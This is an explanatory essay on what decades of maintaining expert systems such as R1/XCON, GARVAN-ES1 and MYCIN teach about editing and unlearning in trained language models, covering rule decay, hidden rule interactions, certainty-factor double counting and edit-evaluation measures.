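# What decades of maintaining expert systems teach about editing learned models

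## What is being edited in an expert system and in a neural network?

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions in a narrow field by applying stored, human-written knowledge, usually if-then rules. The full set of rules is called the rule base. From the 1970s on, companies and hospitals used these programs and had to keep correcting them, often for years, because a rule proved wrong, an expert had left something out, or the products the rules described had changed. A knowledge engineer turns an expert's statements into rules and later repairs them.

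A neural network is a large numerical function whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a rule base. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. They need correcting too, because facts go out of date, training text contains errors, and developers sometimes want to remove something a model has learned. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Developers therefore look for smaller changes to the finished model instead of repeating the whole process to fix one wrong answer.

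Knowledge engineers would have recognised the situation. Some of their methods for finding a fault, confining a change and checking its effects carry over to trained networks and some do not, depending on what a maintainer has to work with in each kind of system.

### One rule from R1

McDermott developed R1, a program that configured VAX-11/780 computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. It read a customer's order, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams for the technician who would assemble the computer (McDermott, *R1*, 1980). Customers could choose from about 420 components, and most of the systems Digital sold were one of a kind (McDermott, *The Formative Years*, 1981). In April 1980 R1 had 772 rules, about three times as many as the prototype had a year earlier.

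These were production rules. A production rule joins a set of conditions to a set of actions, and the actions become available when every condition holds. One of them, DISTRIBUTE-MB-DEVICES-3, concerns massbuses, the channels that connect disk and tape drives to the computer. In plain English it comes to this:

If
- the current subtask is sharing out devices among the massbuses,
- some single-port disk drive has no massbus yet,
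- no dual-port disk drive is still waiting for one,
- R1 has worked out how many devices each massbus should carry,
- some massbus already has a disk drive and should take more, and
- R1 knows which cable will link the new drive to the device before it,

then assign the drive to that massbus.

Someone who knows the hardware can dispute this rule line by line. The third condition, for example, reflects the constraint that dual-port drives should come before single-port drives on a massbus. An engineer who learned that the constraint no longer held would at least know which line to question.

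The conditions refer to working memory, a temporary store that holds descriptions of the components on the order, the partial layout so far, the results of calculations, and a marker for the current subtask. It starts empty and fills as the job proceeds. A separate program, the interpreter, applies the rules to working memory in a repeating cycle. It first matches all the rules against working memory and collects every combination of a rule and a set of entries that satisfies it. An order with two unassigned single-port drives can satisfy the rule above twice, once for each drive. The interpreter then chooses one combination, a step called conflict resolution, and fires the rule by carrying out its actions. Those actions change working memory, so a different set of rules matches on the next pass. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, and a cycle took about 150 milliseconds.

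Often the choice among candidate rules made no difference to R1. Where it did matter, R1 relied heavily on preferring the more specific rule, meaning one that matched everything in working memory that another matched, and more. A rule for an unusual situation could therefore fire before the ordinary rule, and often instead of it. R1 also used this strategy to finish subtasks. Each subtask had a closing rule whose only conditions concerned the subtask marker. Because this rule was more general than every other rule in the group, it fired only when no other rule could.

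"Each rule defines the set of situations to which it is relevant," McDermott wrote in 1981, giving this as a reason why adding knowledge to R1 had been straightforward. He had developed R1 and was judging it in its first years.

R1 stored facts about components in a database, separate from its rules. The database held about eight properties for each component, such as a disk drive's voltage and number of ports. When six experts checked R1's output on 50 real orders in late 1979, this separation let them sort its mistakes. Errors in configuration knowledge went to McDermott, and wrong component descriptions to an engineer at Digital.

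### Weights, layers and hidden vectors

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", for which GPT predicts "Seattle". To write a longer answer, the software adds a token to the text and runs the model again.

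The model consists of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between neurons. GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues studied, has 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors on billions or trillions of examples. Developers call this first, very expensive stage pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

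Inside the model each token has a hidden vector, a list of numbers that every layer revises. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model by current standards, the list has 4,096 entries, as Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. Most language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds two contributions to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a running sum, which in simplified form is:

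new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and often retrieves facts. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden vector after the final layer. Because every layer adds its output to the same sum, changing one layer's weights alters what later layers receive.

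An engineer at Digital could print out the rule DISTRIBUTE-MB-DEVICES-3 and see when it applied and what it would do. A neural network has no comparable line about the Space Needle. Each weight is a single number with no condition attached. In a standard model, it enters the calculation for every prompt, and its value does not show which answers depend on it. The network also has no separate database of facts, because the weights that hold the facts also do the processing.

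Examining neurons instead of individual weights helps only a little. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that each neuron contributes to many pieces of knowledge and each piece of knowledge depends on many neurons. If so, any change to the weights would affect other knowledge too. The rival view, that a network stores each fact in a particular place, remains controversial.

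Two lines of work make the contrast between weights and rules less sharp. Meng and colleagues treat a weight matrix in a feed-forward block as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives the right key. This is about as close as a network comes to a rule's condition and action, but the key is a pattern of thousands of numbers, and a hidden vector can match it to any degree. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tests methods that split weight matrices into components. It removes selected components and compares the change in the intended internal features with the change in all the others. Two methods concentrated the effect on the intended features, while a third usually did no better than a random edit. However, these tests measure only activity inside the network. Even for a component that affects few internal features, there is no readable list of the questions whose answers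 will change.

### Three routes of correction

A weight edit is a small, targeted change to the model's own parameters. The best-known method, Meng and colleagues' Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one layer. Other methods train a second network to predict the change. Either way, the correction becomes part of the model, which runs as fast as before.

An external edit leaves the original weights alone and stores the correction beside them. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, SERAC, which keeps edits in a cache. When a new prompt arrives, a classifier checks whether it falls within the scope of any edit, meaning the set of inputs whose answers that edit should change. If it does, a second model answers using the most relevant edit; otherwise, the original model answers. The classifier is something like the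 if-part of a rule, but it learns its condition from examples and can misclassify prompts. A simpler variant stores the new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question, and adds them to the prompt.

The oldest way to edit a learned model is to train it further, by collecting examples of the right behaviour and fine-tuning on them. This can change the model's whole style of answering as well as a single fact. According to Wang and colleagues, its drawbacks are the amount of computing it requires and the risk that unconstrained changes to the weights will destroy knowledge worth keeping. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists continual fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts among the usual ways of keeping a deployed system up to date.

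These routes overlap. For example, He and colleagues class one common method as a targeted weight edit, but it is also a form of training, since it fine-tunes a single layer while limiting how far any weight may move.

Unlearning can use some of the same tools as editing, but it has a different aim. Editing redirects an input to a new target, whereas unlearning should remove the information altogether (Hossain and Kagal, 2025, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*). Success is usually judged against the model that developers would have obtained by training from scratch without the unwanted data, known as the forget set. As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, if that retrained model would still answer a question correctly because of what it learned from other data, the "unlearned" model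 should too. They would call the goal of matching the retrained model "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample.

### Edit success, generality and locality

A neural network has no written condition that shows how far an edit reaches, so researchers estimate its reach by asking the edited model questions. They have traditionally measured three properties, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes, under a confusing variety of names. All three appear in an example from Meng and colleagues, who edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine.

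| Measure | Other names | Test prompt | Answer that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | reliability, efficacy | Pierre Curie's area of work is | medicine |
| Generality | generalisation, paraphrase score | Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of | medicine |
| Locality | specificity, neighbourhood score | Robert Millikan's area of work is | whatever the model answered before |

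Curie was a physicist. Meng and colleagues chose false statements, almost 22,000 of them, so that an editing method could not score well just because the model already rated the new answer as likely.

Ren and colleagues define edit success as the share of edited prompts on which the edited model gives the new answer, and generality as the same share for rephrasings of those prompts. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model agrees with the original, whether or not the original was right. For example, GPT-2 XL described Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer before the edit, and an editor that leaves this mistake in place passes the test. Two of the editors that Meng and colleagues tried made the model describe him as a medical scientist. Ren and colleagues add a fourth measure, portability, for conclusions that should follow from the new fact.

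An edit can score well on one measure and badly on another. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of their false statements, one at a time, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old. The edits always succeeded on the edited prompts, and they succeeded on 88% of rephrasings. Meng and colleagues also tested neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still right. The original model preferred that answer 78% of the time, but the fine-tuned model did so only 40% of the time. When they capped the size of the weight changes, the figure for neighbouring subjects rose to 70%, but success on rephrasings fell to 49%.

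The choice of unrelated prompts matters just as much. An older benchmark paired each edit with an unrelated fact from a very large pool, and on that test the same kind of fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The damage was mostly close to the edited subject, which the older benchmark seldom tested. No test can cover every input outside an edit's scope, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a locality score holds only for the prompts tested.

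## How did industrial rule bases grow, change and decay?

In April 1979 McDermott demonstrated R1 to about 60 people at Digital. It had about 250 rules from about three months' work and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had half the knowledge it needed and that adding the rest would take four or five months. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task.

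Digital later called the program XCON and kept extending it for years. Polit reported 2,500 rules in *R1 And Beyond*, edited from a 1983 conference talk, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported 6,200 in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | after five months of criticism from experts |
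| June 1980 | 500 | after a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | in use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| about 1983 | 2,500 | configuring every VAX-11 model made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about half the rules changing every year |

Corrections account for only part of this growth. Of the roughly 350 rules that R1 gained in the second half of 1980, about 100 added knowledge that users' problem reports had shown was missing. The other 250 gave R1 new abilities. About 100 of these let it plan the floor layout of a computer room, and another 100 let it follow special instructions for customers who ordered many near-identical systems.

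The last 50 rules came from a complaint in July 1980, when a plant manager told R1's developers that adding missing parts to orders made the program less useful. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete. The plant assembled what it could while asking the customer about the rest, so technicians could not work from a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and two colleagues made R1 configure incomplete orders a second time, leaving out any component whose prerequisites were missing. The original rules had been correct about the hardware, but the people who wrote them had not known how the plant handled incomplete orders.

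Digital added rules to R1 to cover new machines. In October 1980 two employees extended it to a second model, the VAX-11/750, and in 1981 the company began extending it to the PDP-11 family, which had more than ten times as many components as the VAX-11.

The growth of R1's rule base caused difficulties mainly for the people who had to change the rules. The time R1 needed for one step hardly depended on the number of rules, because of the way its interpreter matched them. An average order took longer to process in 1980 than in 1979, but McDermott traced this to more complicated orders, the second pass and a move to a slower machine.

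### Easy to change in 1980, harder in 1987

In April 1980 McDermott reported that refining and extending a system like R1 was "quite easy", which he considered one of the project's two main lessons. When an expert objected to something R1 had done, McDermott found the rule responsible and asked the expert what they would have done instead and how they would have known to do it. Sometimes the answer depended on a fact R1 already had, so McDermott copied the rule and added a condition to the copy. More often R1 lacked the fact, and he also had to write rules to obtain it.

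McDermott called this rule splitting. It worked because the rule to split was easy to find. Each subtask had about eight rules, and it was usually obvious which subtask had gone wrong. Harmful side effects were rare and mostly stayed within the same subtask. The results at the time supported him. R1 had configured more than 300 orders since its formal test in late 1979, and experts had rejected only nine of the configurations. Adding the new abilities of late 1980 also required almost no change to existing rules.

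Seven years later, Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON performed satisfactorily but was increasingly hard to change. Digital was already writing a successor in a new rule language to make maintenance easier. If half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed in a year, its maintainers were handling roughly 250 a month, as many as the whole prototype had contained.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), which describes a similar program at AT&T, gives a slightly different figure. It cites an estimate by Digital that 40 to 50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year. This may be the same estimate in other words. Either way, XCON had to be updated continually.

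Both reports can be right. In 1980 McDermott was repairing rules that he had largely written himself, in a program less than a year and a half old. XCON's maintainers in 1987 had eight times as many rules, most of which someone else had written. Each time a rule is split, the old rule also stays and a near-copy joins it, so similar rules accumulate. By 1981 McDermott was warning that knowledge added piece by piece tends to become convoluted and harder for a maintainer to understand, and his group had already rewritten R1 once.

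His own measurements show that much of R1 consisted of exceptions. He ran it on 20 sample orders and counted how often each rule fired, leaving out the rules that only printed results. About a third fired on every order, and about a third never fired. A maintainer who changed a rarely used rule might wait a long time for an order that showed whether the change was right.

### Who did the maintenance

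In early 1980 McDermott still fixed the rules himself, on monthly visits from Carnegie Mellon University. By May Digital had chosen Arnold Kraft to manage a permanent group of 12, which was complete by December. Five members maintained and extended the rules, and three collected data on components. The remaining three did what Digital called process development, which meant making sure that information passed between R1 and the factories, engineers and sales staff who depended on it. One of their first jobs was to design a form for reporting problems.

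Five people, fewer than half of the group, therefore worked on the rules themselves. Their programming experience ranged from almost none to a great deal, and they needed about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, the language of the rules. McDermott judged that they could then make suitable changes whenever R1 was found to lack knowledge.

Polit, who worked at Digital, described a harder handover. Most of the group were engineers with no AI expertise. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over a program that had by then grown to about 1,000 rules. The accounts are compatible if a person can learn to write a rule in three months but needs much longer to learn what the existing rules are for.

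Digital had to train maintainers again for XSEL, a program that helped sales staff choose components, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. It set up a formal programme with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems. Together these took about a year, as long as the first group had needed. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and by his account Digital had "learned the hard way" that it required specially trained people. Eventually the product knowledge became too complex for any one person to maintain. According to Wright and colleagues, Digital responded by dividing the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise.

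### GARVAN-ES1 and its rules

A medical program with about a tenth as many rules also became difficult to maintain. GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid hormone tests for a laboratory in Sydney and wrote a comment on each result for the doctor. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Its developers built much of it while it was in use, and it reached about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* reports that by then developers could add only about two rules a day.

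Such programs normally grew while in use. PEIRS, a later system that commented on other laboratory tests, had about 200 rules when it entered routine use and grew to about 1,800, according to Kang, Preston and Compton in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. PEIRS used ripple-down rules, a structure its designers developed because of their years of work on GARVAN-ES1.

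*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989) is very probably a version of GARVAN-ES1's rule base, since it uses the names for test results and patient details that Gaines and Compton list. Two of its rules concern patients who take thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, to replace what their own gland fails to make. The rule for commenting that a patient is getting too little (20601) has three conditions, while the rule for commenting that a patient is getting too much (21200) has 19.

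Rule 21200 begins with three alternative patterns of raised hormones, each repeating the condition that the patient is taking thyroxine. It then requires the readings to be clearly high, not borderline. Finally, it requires a low level of TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Five of the 19 conditions refer to patterns that other rules must establish first. People seem to have kept adding cases to the rule, although nothing in it shows which patient prompted which condition.

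Other rules search the doctor's handwritten or typed notes for words, and their history of repairs is easier to guess. To find out whether a patient takes thyroxine, the program looks for "thyroxin", "throxin" and "thryoxin". To detect an overactive thyroid, it accepts "graves", "guaves" and "gaves" as spellings of Graves' disease. Presumably nobody thought of "guaves" in advance, and someone added it to the list after finding out why the program had missed a patient.

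The file also contains harmless mistakes. Rule 11400 appears twice, with only the diagnosis class number changed. Part of rule 10550 applies only when a test is both missing and normal, which is impossible. A parallel rule for low results suggests that the author meant to name a different test the second time. The mistake affects no patient because rule 10540 already covers the case, so nobody had much reason to notice it. A maintainer new to the file would still have to work this out before deciding that the condition was safe to remove.

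### Rules that nobody changed

Gaines and Compton also measured what would have happened to a set of thyroid rules without maintenance. They divided 43,472 diagnosed cases from late 1979 to early 1990, in order, into eight equal blocks. A program called Induct derived a set of rules from each block, and they tested every set on all the blocks. The table compares the oldest rules with those derived from the block just before the one being tested.

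| Block tested | Errors, rules from block 1 | Errors, rules from the previous block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 12.3% | 3.8% |

The first set of rules was wrong on only 0.5% of the cases from which Induct had derived it, but the same rules, unchanged, were wrong on 14% of the fifth block. That is a poor result for this kind of work, because a program that always reported "no disorder" would have been wrong on only 23% of the Garvan cases that Kang and colleagues used, where 77% of patients had no thyroid diagnosis.

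Gaines and Compton ran a second test in which Induct derived new rules after every 500 cases, using all the cases so far, and then used them to predict the next 500. Even these updated rules did badly in late 1984, which Gaines and Compton link to changes in hospital procedure made when development of the expert system began. The error rate fell steadily from 1985 and was below 2% for a time towards the end of the decade.

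Newer rules also failed on older cases. Rules from the last block gave the wrong answer for 26% of the cases in the second block. This makes it harder to check new rules against old cases, because a disagreement may mean that the new rule is wrong or that the old answer no longer applies.

Since Induct learned its rules from examples, these results bear on neural networks as well as on hand-written rules. A model that nobody edits can still get worse at its job. Gaines and Compton could start again whenever they liked, because Induct needed only 154 seconds to derive a complete set of rules from 9,514 cases. Retraining a large language model from scratch takes too much time and computation for its developer to do the same.

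### Causes of decay

A rule base can decay in two ways. It can give more wrong answers, as the unmaintained thyroid rules did, or it can keep giving good answers while each change takes more work, as happened with XCON. The first problem comes mostly from changes in the outside world, and the second from how maintainers respond to those changes and what they forget.

Configuration programs had to change whenever the products did. At AT&T, Wright and colleagues saw some products change almost as fast as Digital's, and they thought the timing of the changes caused more trouble than the amount. Engineers could not choose when changes came, and a program that could not produce a valid order for a new product was of little use to salespeople. Legal expert systems had a similar problem. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) note that legislators amend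 and repeal laws at irregular and unpredictable intervals, and think that this has limited the systems' practical use.

Rule bases would have needed further changes even if the fields they covered had stayed the same. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites Compton and colleagues' experience with an expert system that always needed one more essential change. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* offers an explanation. A practical system covers a huge number of possible combinations of data, and its builders can ask an expert about only a few. Most of the rest may never occur, but nobody knows in advance which will, so even a system that seems fairly complete can make a stupid mistake.

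Asking experts to be more thorough did not help much. When McDermott pressed Digital's experts for exceptions, they typically assured him that he had everything relevant. Then they looked at R1's output and asked how it could possibly have done that. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once they had explained it. Kang and colleagues describe the same difficulty from their work on GARVAN-ES1. In their view, experts justify a judgement rather than report how they reached it, and the justification varies with the situation in which someone asks for it. A rule based on such a justification suits the case under discussion but may not suit the next one, so special cases accumulate even when everyone is competent and careful.

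Changes in a program's surroundings are harder to notice than changes in its subject. Rule 10220 in the thyroid file marks a woman of childbearing age as pregnant if the test request came from the source "#STMW", presumably a maternity unit. If the hospital gave that unit a new code, the rule would stop firing, even though its medical reasoning was as good as before. The program would go on writing reports without producing an error message, and any later rule that checked for pregnancy could get the wrong answer.

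Digital had some protection against this kind of failure, because a supervisor checked each of R1's diagrams and a technician then had to build a computer from it. A doctor who receives a plausible comment on a blood test has less reason to suspect that a rule did not fire. The maintainers of GARVAN-ES1 would have had to watch for changes in the hospital's codes as well as in medicine, and the people who assign ward codes may not know that a rule depends on them.

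Finally, maintainers lose track of why a rule exists. Wright and colleagues found that many of the rules about which AT&T components could go together followed from the physical structure of the equipment. Others reflected marketing decisions, or made the product easier to order or cheaper to manufacture. An engineer can check a physical constraint against the hardware years later, but checking a marketing constraint requires finding the person who decided on it or a record of the decision.

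In the thyroid file, five consecutive rules carry the note "possibly wrong see ken". The rules cover patients who have had thyroid surgery, been treated with radioactive iodine, or been tested for screening. Whoever wrote the note didn't record what might be wrong. A colleague could settle the matter in a short conversation while Ken worked nearby, but without him a maintainer would have had to work out what the objection was before deciding whether it was right.

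## Why did changing one rule disturb others?

Stanford University researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the likely bacteria behind blood infections and meningitis and recommend antibiotics. They assumed that a medical expert could always write a new rule without examining the rest of the rule base. They partly retracted this in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter about how they acquired the rules. Some experts worked better when they could see similar rules first, mostly because they had trouble deciding how much weight to give a new piece of evidence. The developers had also assumed, "incorrectly", that experts didn't need to learn how the program used its rules and combined their conclusions.

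The original assumption was reasonable because no rule in MYCIN called another by name, so the program kept running when somebody added or removed one. To answer a question, such as which bacterium was present, MYCIN tried every relevant rule and combined the results. Experts therefore did not have to worry about the order of the rules, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter by the same team.

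### Two meanings of modularity

Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, argued that people were using "modularity" for two different properties. A rule base has syntactic modularity if a maintainer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. It has semantic modularity if adding or deleting a rule leaves the others as valid as before.

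Rules have the first property by design, and they have the second if they are certain. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no other rule can make that less true. At worst, a maintainer can add a rule that contradicts it.

Most of MYCIN's rules were uncertain. Each carried a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that states how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. One rule gave a factor of 0.9 to the conclusion that an organism was *Bacteroides* if it had certain laboratory characteristics, came from the blood, and had probably entered the body through the gut. Because a rule has only one such number, the program has to treat the evidence as equally strong whatever else it knows. Heckerman and Horvitz wrote this assumption as

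CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

where H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, e is whatever the program already knows, and ∅ means that it knows nothing else relevant.

The assumption fails even in very simple problems. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz describe three jars of jelly beans. The first has one black bean and one white, the second has two white, and the third has two black. Someone picks a jar at random, draws a bean, puts it back and draws again. If the first bean is black, the chance that it came from the first jar is still one in three, so the rule "if black, then first jar" should have a certainty factor of 0. But if the first bean is white and the second is black, both must have come from the first jar, so the same rule should have a factor of 1.

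Heckerman and Horvitz showed what it would take for a fixed number to be right when several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis. The evidence must be conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false:

p(E | H and e) = p(E | H)

p(E | not H and e) = p(E | not H)

In other words, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the earlier evidence must not change what we expect to see next. The jars break the second condition because "not the first jar" covers both the all-white jar and the all-black jar, and an earlier white bean shows which of the two is still possible. The same problem arises whenever there are three or more competing answers, and a doctor identifying a bacterium usually has many more. Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, found that INTERNIST-1, another medical expert system, relied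 on the same hidden assumption as MYCIN.

### A worked example

When two rules supported the same conclusion, with strengths x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 - x), so the second rule closed a fraction y of the gap between x and 1. When one rule's conclusion was a condition of another rule, MYCIN multiplied the support for that conclusion by the second rule's certainty factor, as Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

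Suppose a program's existing rules give a strength of 0.6 to the conclusion that a patient has a certain infection. A later rule, with a certainty factor of 0.7, recommends treatment if the patient has the infection, and the program acts on any recommendation with a strength above 0.5. A maintainer now adds a rule that supports the same conclusion about the infection, with a certainty factor of 0.5.

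| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the infection | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 - 0.6) = 0.8 |
| Support for treatment | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Program recommends treatment? | no | yes |

Nobody edited the treatment rule, but the program now recommends treatment for a patient it would previously have left untreated.

This may be an improvement if the new rule brings in separate evidence, since the maintainer presumably wanted the program to be more confident. But if the new rule relies on the same evidence as an old one, the program becomes too confident. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. Three reports are much more convincing than one, unless they all came from the same source. A program with one rule for each report would count that source three times. Likewise, if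 the new infection rule only restates the evidence behind the old ones, support should have stayed at 0.6 and the program should not have recommended treatment.

Even a change of wording could have this effect. MYCIN's developers encouraged experts to split a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. If A, B and C are all certain and every rule has a certainty factor of 0.5, the original rule supports D at 0.5, while the three separate rules together support it at 0.875. The MYCIN team acknowledged the discrepancy in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, their chapter on certainty factors, but doubted that it mattered much in practice.

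MYCIN treated a conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as unknown, so rules that depended on that conclusion did not fire. In 1976 Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them factors between 0.05 and 0.2 so that small clues would add up. Two rules with a factor of 0.1 give a combined factor of 0.19, so the dependent rules still do not fire. Adding a third raises it to 0.271, and the dependent rules can fire.

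The team knew about double counting early on. Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's main developers, wrote in his thesis that experts must group dependent pieces of evidence in a single rule, and that someone must check each new rule for improper interactions with the rest. But experts could follow this advice only by reading the existing rules, which MYCIN's design was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Repairs that need further repairs

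Some interactions are harder to fix than double counting, because each rule is sensible on its own and the mistake appears only when the program uses them together. Heckerman gives the example of Mr Holmes, whose neighbours phone to say his burglar alarm is ringing. A small rule base for this example includes the rule "if alarm, then burglary", with a certainty factor of 0.99.

Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and that the radio would report an earthquake. A maintainer adds two rules:

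- if the radio reports an earthquake, there was an earthquake (0.9998)
- if there was an earthquake, the alarm is ringing (0.95)

Both rules are reasonable, but now a radio report of an earthquake gives burglary a certainty factor of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, even if nobody has phoned. An earthquake should instead make burglary a *less* likely explanation of the alarm. The old rule, which infers burglary from the alarm, was safe only while all the evidence for the alarm came from people who had heard it.

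The obvious repair is to add the rule "if earthquake, then burglary" with a factor of -0.7, so that an earthquake counts against a burglary. But the new rule also lowers Holmes's belief in a burglary when nobody has reported an alarm, and in that case news of an earthquake should not affect it. To get every case right, the maintainer has to write a rule for each combination of phone calls and radio reports, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues.

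MYCIN's experts handled some of these cases by writing the exception into the rule. A certain kind of rash is evidence of *Neisseria* bacteria, for example, but leukaemia can cause it too, so the rule required that the patient not have leukaemia. This works as long as the expert thinks of every other cause. If someone later adds another disease that causes the rash, they have to remember to change the *Neisseria* rule as well.

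Heckerman and Horvitz recommended belief networks instead. A belief network is a diagram of which facts directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. If Holmes realises that it is the first of April and his neighbour may be joking, a maintainer adds an arrow from "April Fools' Day" to "phone call" and revises only the table for the phone call. This is a weaker kind of modularity, because the change still affects an existing table, but the diagram shows the maintainer which one. The drawback is that each table needs an entry for every combination of direct causes. Shortliffe, who had devised certainty factors with Buchanan, later wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman. The paper describes the limits of certainty factors and calls belief networks a promising alternative.

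### How much this mattered in MYCIN

MYCIN's developers argued about these problems by email in February and March 1976. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse. Yu replied that adding a rule was easy, but that things became difficult when the program then began giving incorrect therapy. He thought an outsider's new rule for blood infections would probably cause a malfunction. He was more confident in his own meningitis rules because he had set fixed reference points for choosing their certainty factors.

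William Clancey, then a student on the project, tested the idea of modularity on three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, many clouds support it at 0.1, and summer opposes it at -0.9. When all three applied, MYCIN's arithmetic gave -0.71. Clancey's judgement was 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are stronger evidence in summer, when he expects neither. He concluded that he had been wrong to assume that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". A neural network doesn't look modular, and edits to its shared weights can interfere with one another.

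MYCIN's advice was less fragile than the umbrella example suggests. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the certainty factors to a coarser scale. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three.

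*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons for this. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and often only one rule supported a conclusion, so there was little to combine. A single antibiotic also works against many organisms, so the program could misidentify the organism and still recommend the right drug. A program that had to name a single best diagnosis would have had less room for error.

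This is good evidence that experts did not need to choose certainty factors very precisely, but weaker evidence that they could add rules safely. Rounding moves some factors up and others down, so the errors can partly cancel out, whereas counting the same supporting evidence twice always makes the program more confident. Clancey and Cooper also kept the same set of rules throughout, so they did not test adding rules.

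### Order, exceptions and hidden strategy

Rules can interact even when a system does not calculate with uncertainty. In *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, Compton, Ramadan and colleagues look back on early rule-based systems in general, including those written in R1's language, OPS5. They agree that adding rules was very easy, but say that new ones "invariably affected the prior performance of the system".

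R1's preference for specific rules can make a change to one rule disturb others. A maintainer might add a condition to a rule so that it fires in fewer situations. The extra condition also makes the rule more specific, so it may now fire before a rule that used to come first.

MYCIN had a similar dependence in its default rules, which it tried only after all other rules on the same subject. One default rule supplied a guess about an organism's response to oxygen if the response was still unknown and the culture was more than two days old. If an expert added a rule that determined the response first, the default rule would stop firing, even though neither rule referred to the other.

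Clancey found more hidden dependencies when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, examines a rule that suggests two possible organisms if

1. the patient has meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

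Only the last condition is the rule's medical evidence. The first three establish the context, and their order makes MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. The fourth stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. MYCIN's rule language did not distinguish between these purposes. About 40 rules began with similar conditions, and together they made the program consider general diagnoses before specific ones, a strategy nobody had written down explicitly. A maintainer who moved a condition to make a rule easier to read could change the order of the program's questions.

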